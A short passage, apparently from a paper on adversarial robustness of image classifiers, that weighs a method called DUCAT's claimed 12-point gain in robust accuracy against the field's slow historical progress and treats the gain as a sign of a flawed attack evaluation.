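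The last row mixes the effects of data, size and computing time, so it doesn't show what the synthetic images contribute alone. Still, no change of loss or output function has come near its result and survived an adaptive attack. Wang and colleagues estimate that, without extra data, the best robust accuracy has risen by about one percentage point a year since 2018. DUCAT's apparent gain of 12 points from new outputs and labels was therefore reason enough to look for a flaw in the attack.
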